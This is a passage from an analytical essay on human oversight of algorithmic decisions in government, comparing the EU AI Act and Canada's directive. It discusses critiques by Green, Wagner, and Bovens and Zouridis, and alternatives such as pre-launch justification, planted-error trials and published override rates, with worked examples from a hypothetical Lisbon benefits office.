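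In the EU, the applicant can ask for some of this herself. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not which employee did so. The dates would show if nobody had opened the file before the refusal, but not whether someone spent 30 seconds or half an hour on it. The GDPR also requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles. An agency with no evidence of meaningful review is therefore in a weak position before a regulator, even if the applicant has little evidence of her own.

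Canadian applicants have to make the case themselves, and the working records may be missing. In *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a refused study permit, the parties disputed whether the court record was deficient without Chinook spreadsheets, which IRCC had not kept. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* explains that the court dismissed the case on other grounds and left the point open. This is a problem for applicants because the court later wanted clear evidence of how the software had affected an officer, and the spreadsheet might have been part of that evidence. The directive's 2023 text requires documentation of a system's decisions and reserves a right to inspect proprietary software for court proceedings, but that right belongs to the government, which is the opposing party in these cases.

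People can also pool their evidence. If 200 refused applicants in Lisbon compared their files, they might find a pattern that no single file reveals. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. In a study covered in *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026), the European Trade Union Institute warns that the Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data rights.

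The pending amendment could make such requests riskier. The Council of the EU's May draft would let an organisation charge for or refuse an access request if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. Examples include requests intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" or to burden public authorities. An applicant who wants her file in order to sue a welfare agency is not making an abusive request, but the agency would be the first to decide whether to treat it as one.

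## Do oversight duties legitimise flawed systems, and what could replace them?

An oversight duty can make a flawed system look safe if an agency treats a caseworker's presence as proof that someone catches the errors. Green argues that governments do this routinely, and that they should have to justify a system before they use it instead of relying on a person to correct it afterwards. His criticism applies to parts of both the AI Act and the Directive, but neither relies on human oversight alone, and the alternatives also have weaknesses.

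### Green's argument

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. The documents were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal human |
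| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | The 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely help or are very hard to achieve |

His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments fear that algorithms will make errors, discriminate and ignore individual circumstances, so they allow them on condition that a person oversees the results.
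2. People cannot reliably find the errors or supply the missing judgment, so most of the risk remains.
3. The condition still reassures officials and the public, and governments adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When a tool harms someone, its vendor and the agency's leaders blame the employee who was there to catch the mistake.

The second step rests on evidence like that from experiments on overseers. Green adds a structural reason, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

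Green's main example for the third step is *State v. Loomis*, which Wisconsin's Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score of a defendant's risk of being arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score has no purpose unless it can change sentences, and that if it can, it has to be good enough to do so. He thinks the court should have examined the tool instead of relying on the judge's discretion.

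Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after an incorrect face-recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" but had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but considers the people who chose the system more responsible.

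The 96% figure shows the limits of even careful checking when a tool is poor. Of 100 matches, 96 would be false and four genuine. Under the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification, two independent reviewers who each misjudge one match in ten would confirm about one of the false matches and three of the genuine ones. Nearly a quarter of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. With only one such reviewer, nearly three-quarters would be wrong.

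Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify every system. Error-free face recognition could still expand surveillance, and good oversight would make it harder for critics to object. This argument is about what governments should be allowed to do, so experiments on overseers could not settle it.

### Wagner's criteria for real involvement

The idea of quasi-automation, in which a person only rubber-stamps the machine's output, supports Green's charge. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) defined the term and gave examples of people who have almost no time to decide. Drivers of partly self-driving cars need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, which is too long in most emergencies. EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Facebook's moderators have a few seconds for each post.

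Wagner argues that organisations keep people in such positions partly to reassure the public and to have someone who can be held liable. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the human part of a decision may be a look lasting "three to five seconds", and that its purpose is to evade legal rules.

He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. The table applies them to both rules.

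| Wagner's criterion | EU AI Act | Canada's directive, 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | No minimum | No minimum |
| Qualification | Necessary competence and training | Documentation at Level II, courses at Levels III and IV |
| Liability placed on the overseer | Duties fall on provider and deployer | Duties fall on the assistant deputy minister |
| Support | "Necessary support", undefined | Nothing specific beyond training |
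| System adapted to the person | Provider must design tools for oversight | Intervention points at Levels III and IV |
| Access to information | Overseer can interpret the output, with no express right to the whole file | Nothing specific about what the officer sees |
| Power to change the result, and regular use of it | Power to override, with no duty to use it | Final decision at Levels III and IV, with no duty to depart from the output |

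The AI Act does better than the directive on most of these points, especially system design. Neither guarantees enough time for review, which probably matters most in a busy office. The Lisbon caseworker, with four minutes per file, could have all five abilities in Article 14 and still be close to a rubber stamp. The criteria are matters of degree, and Wagner sets no thresholds. A regulator could use them to decide which offices to inspect, but would find it harder to base a fine on them.

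Under Wagner's liability criterion, the more liability a person carries for failures, the more likely it is that their employer put them there to carry it. Both rules pass this test on paper because they place their duties on organisations or senior officials, but a caseworker can still face discipline from her employer after a scandal. Wagner points to EU aviation law, which calls for a "just culture". Airlines and airports should not punish front-line staff for decisions that match their experience and training, though they may still punish gross negligence. Article 14 and the 2023 text of the directive offer overseers no such protection.

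### When designers hold the discretion

A caseworker's oversight also matters less if somebody else has already made the important choices. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced how these choices moved away from caseworkers in large Dutch agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet citizens and decide their cases with considerable freedom. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through software that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases, and the people who design it matter most.

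Dutch student grants went through all three stages. At first, officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them to ask how they were doing. Once, the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. From 1986, the staff mostly typed in forms, and the computer decided without them. An official took up a case only if the student objected.

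The designers of such a system must turn vague legal terms into exact instructions. Bovens and Zouridis regard this as a new form of discretion, closer to making rules than to applying them. In the student grants system, the designers' treatment of travel expenses affected every student concerned until an administrative court rejected it.

The benefits tool would give its designers similar power. If the Toronto firm set the threshold for flagging income mismatches at 5% instead of 10%, 300 of the Lisbon agency's 10,000 monthly recommendations might change. A caseworker who handles 800 files a month would see about 24 of them. She could correct those 24 if she recognised the problem, but she could not change the threshold.

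Software can also decide which cases a person sees. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decide some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people in the Netherlands file each year. Fraud-risk rules select the rest for officials. If those rules miss a type of error, no official will look at the affected returns. Even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software in the tax and child benefit systems.

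Power has shifted less completely than the term "system-level bureaucracy" suggests. Zouridis and colleagues cite research on inspectors who found ways to preserve their freedom, and on agencies where front-line discretion survived but became less visible. Ministers and senior managers must still approve new applications, so someone with formal authority remains answerable. However, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry showed that political control over government IT was quite limited.

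Automation removed some serious injustices too. Before automation, officials had given a female student a smaller grant than a male one because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that screen-level bureaucracy may be only the "third-best option". Groothuis and Svensson's study is from 2000 and concerned expert systems, so its findings may not apply to machine learning. But it raises the possibility that a person working with partial automation does worse than either a person or a machine working alone, and both the AI Act and the Directive permit that combination.

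### How well the charge fits the two rules

Green judged the Commission's proposal of April 2021 and the version of Canada's directive in force that year. Besides a human decision, the directive already required departments to monitor outcomes, validate data, consult an expert and train employees. The AI Act also requires good data, accuracy and records, and uses oversight mainly for the risks that remain. An agency that met all these duties would not rely on its caseworkers to make a bad tool safe.

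Green knew this, and cites both rules as examples of laws that require an assessment in advance. He complains more narrowly that no policy he surveyed required anyone to test the human and the algorithm together before launch, consider whether the type of decision suited an algorithm, or get public approval.

Much of that complaint still stands. The 2023 text of the directive requires tests of the data and model but not of the officers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring tests of those people, and the draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias. But neither the directive nor Article 14 expressly requires evidence before launch that people and the tool make better decisions together.

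Public approval is also missing. Canada comes close at Level IV, where the system needs approval from the Treasury Board, whose members are ministers who answer to Parliament. But the 2023 text does not require a public debate first, and the immigration department's published assessments had all been Level II.

Green worries most about a loophole that lets agencies avoid a rule by adding a person to the decision, as they can with Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act and Canada's directive largely lack this loophole, because an agency that adds a person still has to meet its other duties under them. At most, planning only partial automation might lower a system's score in the directive's questionnaire.

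Green has less evidence that oversight duties legitimise bad tools than that people oversee them poorly. He does show that agencies use oversight as a defence. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, then described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Allegheny County said its child-welfare tool had few adverse effects because staff used their own discretion. But these examples don't show that either agency would have given up its tool without an oversight requirement. Either might have automated the decision completely instead. A duty to employ caseworkers can also discourage an agency from buying a tool, because it removes much of the saving. Allegheny County's defence was partly right, since its hotline staff overrode many faulty scores.

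### Accountability and a hearing

Corrêa and colleagues defend oversight as a means to fairness. They expect it to reduce bias, which depends on how well overseers spot bias. They also value it for accountability and empathy, which could justify a human role even where oversight does not improve accuracy.

Their argument from accountability starts from the fact that software has no legal personality. It cannot compensate a victim, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. If a doctor has to confirm a machine's diagnosis, the patient has someone who must justify it and can be held liable for any harm.

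This is hard to reconcile with Wagner's warning about people whose main function is to take the blame. Corrêa and colleagues recognise the danger and say that the AI Act misplaces accountability where it gives people tasks beyond their capacity. *Don't blame me* (2026) adopts the view that a person can be held responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions caused it and they understood the situation well enough. In its experiment, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

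A caseworker who cannot find the income record doesn't understand the situation, and one who needs permission to grant a benefit has little power over the outcome. Naming either as the person responsible gives the applicant someone to blame who could not have prevented the mistake. Accountability is therefore a better argument for placing duties on providers, agencies and senior officials than for requiring a caseworker to sign off on decisions.

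The caseworker's more distinctive role is to empathise. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who notices that a student keeps failing, talks to the student, and learns about an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings who need care at home. The teacher can then extend a deadline or arrange support, while a system that applied fixed standards would only record the failures. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, which suggests that dignity matters as well as accuracy.

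But officials do not extend their empathy equally, so the discretion that can help a person whose situation a rule overlooks can also hurt someone the official dislikes. The Dutch official who looked at a student's car was also considering individual circumstances. Green cites studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Empathy also requires contact. The teacher learned about the student's situation by asking, but neither Article 14 nor the directive's 2023 text requires an overseer to speak to the applicant. Bovens and Zouridis propose hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances the software leaves out, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess someone's situation on request. This would concentrate staff time on the people who ask for it. If 5% of the Lisbon agency's 10,000 monthly applicants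 asked for an assessment and each took an hour, the agency would need 500 staff hours a month, compared with about 3,300 to spend 20 minutes on every file.

Green objects that review on request puts the burden on people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to ask for it. The agency could instead offer everyone a conversation before a refusal takes effect, but with 3,000 refusals a month, that would take almost as long as reading every file.

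### Justifying a system before launch

Green wants government agencies to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing and then obtain public approval before using it. He would not abolish human oversight or ban algorithms from government.

The agency would first check whether the use crosses a "red line", meaning that it is unacceptable however accurate the tool is. If not, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. Green's advice depends on the combination:

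- If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the tool should make most decisions, with people mainly supervising.
- If the decision needs much discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

Checking an applicant's age against a fixed limit belongs in the first group. Deciding a disability benefit claim probably belongs among the mixed cases even if the tool is accurate, because officials have to judge how an illness affects someone's daily life. The Lisbon agency would then need evidence that its caseworkers decide better with the tool than without it.

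To get that evidence, Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with practitioners. If 30 caseworkers each judged 50 old files at 20 minutes a file, the judging would take 500 working hours. Large agencies could spare the time, but a small town might need to use the results of another town's trial. Those results might not transfer, since Green notes that people's responses to algorithms depend on local details. He therefore also wants agencies to plan how they will monitor oversight after launch.

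He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting before voting. He suggests that larger governments use the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments and explains how its final version responds to them. Courts often check that it has done so.

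This would shift the debate after a failure from whether a caseworker was careful enough to whether the agency should have adopted the tool. It would also delay useful systems, and organised groups would probably comment more often than benefit claimants. Voters may also approve a tool that harms people they care little about, such as visitor visa applicants, who have no vote in the country they want to visit. Notice and comment might protect them better than a council vote, since the agency would have to answer a well-founded objection whoever raised it.

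Bovens and Zouridis suggest related controls on designers, such as reviews of government software by a national audit office and public access to decision trees. Decision trees are fairly easy to publish and read, but the rules inside an old tax system are not if the agency's own experts cannot isolate them.

### Better conditions for overseers, and checks on them

Other proposals keep the human overseer but try to make the role work. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

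- Causal power means that they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access means that they know enough about the situation, the system and the effects of intervening.
- Self-control means that they can act purposefully, which fatigue or distraction may prevent.
- Fitting intentions mean that they are willing to make the effort the role requires.

All four conditions are necessary, so an agency could use them to look for the weakest point in its oversight. In the Lisbon office, a better screen would improve epistemic access but would not help a caseworker who is exhausted by her fortieth file or wants to please a supervisor. Article 14 mainly supports the first two conditions, and Article 26(2) adds authority and training. Neither article requires an agency to remove incentives that discourage overrides.

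*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) proposes making oversight work more motivating and satisfying, so that overseers are more likely to want to do it well. It concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Improving these jobs also costs money, because it means longer reviews, more varied tasks and fewer files per person.

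An agency cannot easily tell whether its staff meet the four conditions. The required level of knowledge or power varies with the context, and a manager cannot observe an intention. After a caseworker misses an error, one can always say that she lacked epistemic access, but this explains little and gives the agency no advance warning unless it can measure that access separately.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), which Corrêa and colleagues cite, Laux draws on democratic theory. Democracies do not assume that officeholders are competent and honest, so they surround them with checks, and Laux would treat overseers the same way. In the benefits office, this could mean that caseworkers give reasons for their decisions, rotate between types of claim, and have a random sample of their files read by someone outside their line of management. Rereading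 2% of 10,000 files a month would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each.

Second readers, however, may trust the same recommendation for the same reasons. The check is more useful if they don't see the tool's output or the first decision until they have made their own. Close monitoring could also make caseworkers defensive. If a supervisor questions every override but never an acceptance, agreeing with the tool is safest for the caseworker.

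### Trials with planted errors

An agency could measure oversight directly by planting errors for reviewers to catch. AESIA recommends this for training and before launch. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) warns policymakers not to confuse "human presence with human judgment". In Spatola's research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A caseworker who passes a test in her first week might therefore fail it a year later, which is a reason to repeat the tests after people have used the tool for some time.

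Suppose the Lisbon agency gave its staff 50 files with planted errors and 200 without. If they caught 20 of the errors and wrongly reversed ten of the correct recommendations, the agency could estimate the two rates as follows:

- Staff catch about 40% of errors, with a plausible range of roughly 27% to 54%.
- They wrongly reverse about 5% of correct recommendations, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 9%.

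If the tool gets 50 of every 1,000 real cases wrong, the second rate is well above the 2.1% limit for overseers who catch 40% of errors, so the trial would suggest that this oversight was adding errors. The trial would take about 83 working hours at 20 minutes a file. It would provide little evidence about any one caseworker, because each would see only a few of the planted errors.

The main objection is that staff may be more alert in a test than in ordinary work, partly because one file in five contains an error in this trial, compared with one in 20 in real use. At the real rate, a trial with 50 errors would need 1,000 files and take about 333 hours. The agency could hide invented applicants among real ones so that staff don't know which files are tests, but it would have to stop any resulting letters or payments, and caseworkers may resent being tested secretly. Using the results to redesign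 the screen or the workload, and not to punish individuals, would reduce that resentment.

### Publishing override rates

Publishing how often staff override a system is the cheapest of these proposals once an agency keeps the necessary records. Journalists and researchers could compare override rates across offices, and a sudden change might reveal a faulty update or a new target. Green suggests tracking overrides by race to look for disparities. Neither Article 14 nor the 2023 text of the directive requires agencies to publish these figures.

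However, a single rate is weak evidence. The table shows four imaginary offices that each handle 1,000 cases with a tool that gets 50 of them wrong.

| Office | Override rate | Tool's errors corrected | Correct outputs reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 10% | 5 | 95 | 140 |
| C | 2% | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 2% | 1 | 19 | 68 |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but B makes more than twice as many wrong decisions. The same is true of C and D. Office C has a low override rate and the best results, although an observer might suspect its staff of rubber-stamping. It would be judged poorly on Wagner's view that overseers should regularly disagree with the machine.

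Green notices the same problem in official guidance that treats frequent agreement with a tool as a sign of automation. He argues that if a tool needs many overrides before anyone can trust it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Publishing the override rate could make matters worse, because a manager who fears being accused of rubber-stamping could tell staff to override one case in ten, and they could meet that target by reversing good recommendations.

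The figures are more informative if independent experts also re-decide a random sample of the cases, including those in which staff accepted the recommendation. Reviewing 300 accepted recommendations and 100 overrides would take about 133 hours. If the experts found no mistakes among the 300, the true error rate for accepted recommendations would probably be below 1%. They would need the original evidence, such as the payslips, because an expert who saw only the tool's summary would repeat any error it contained.
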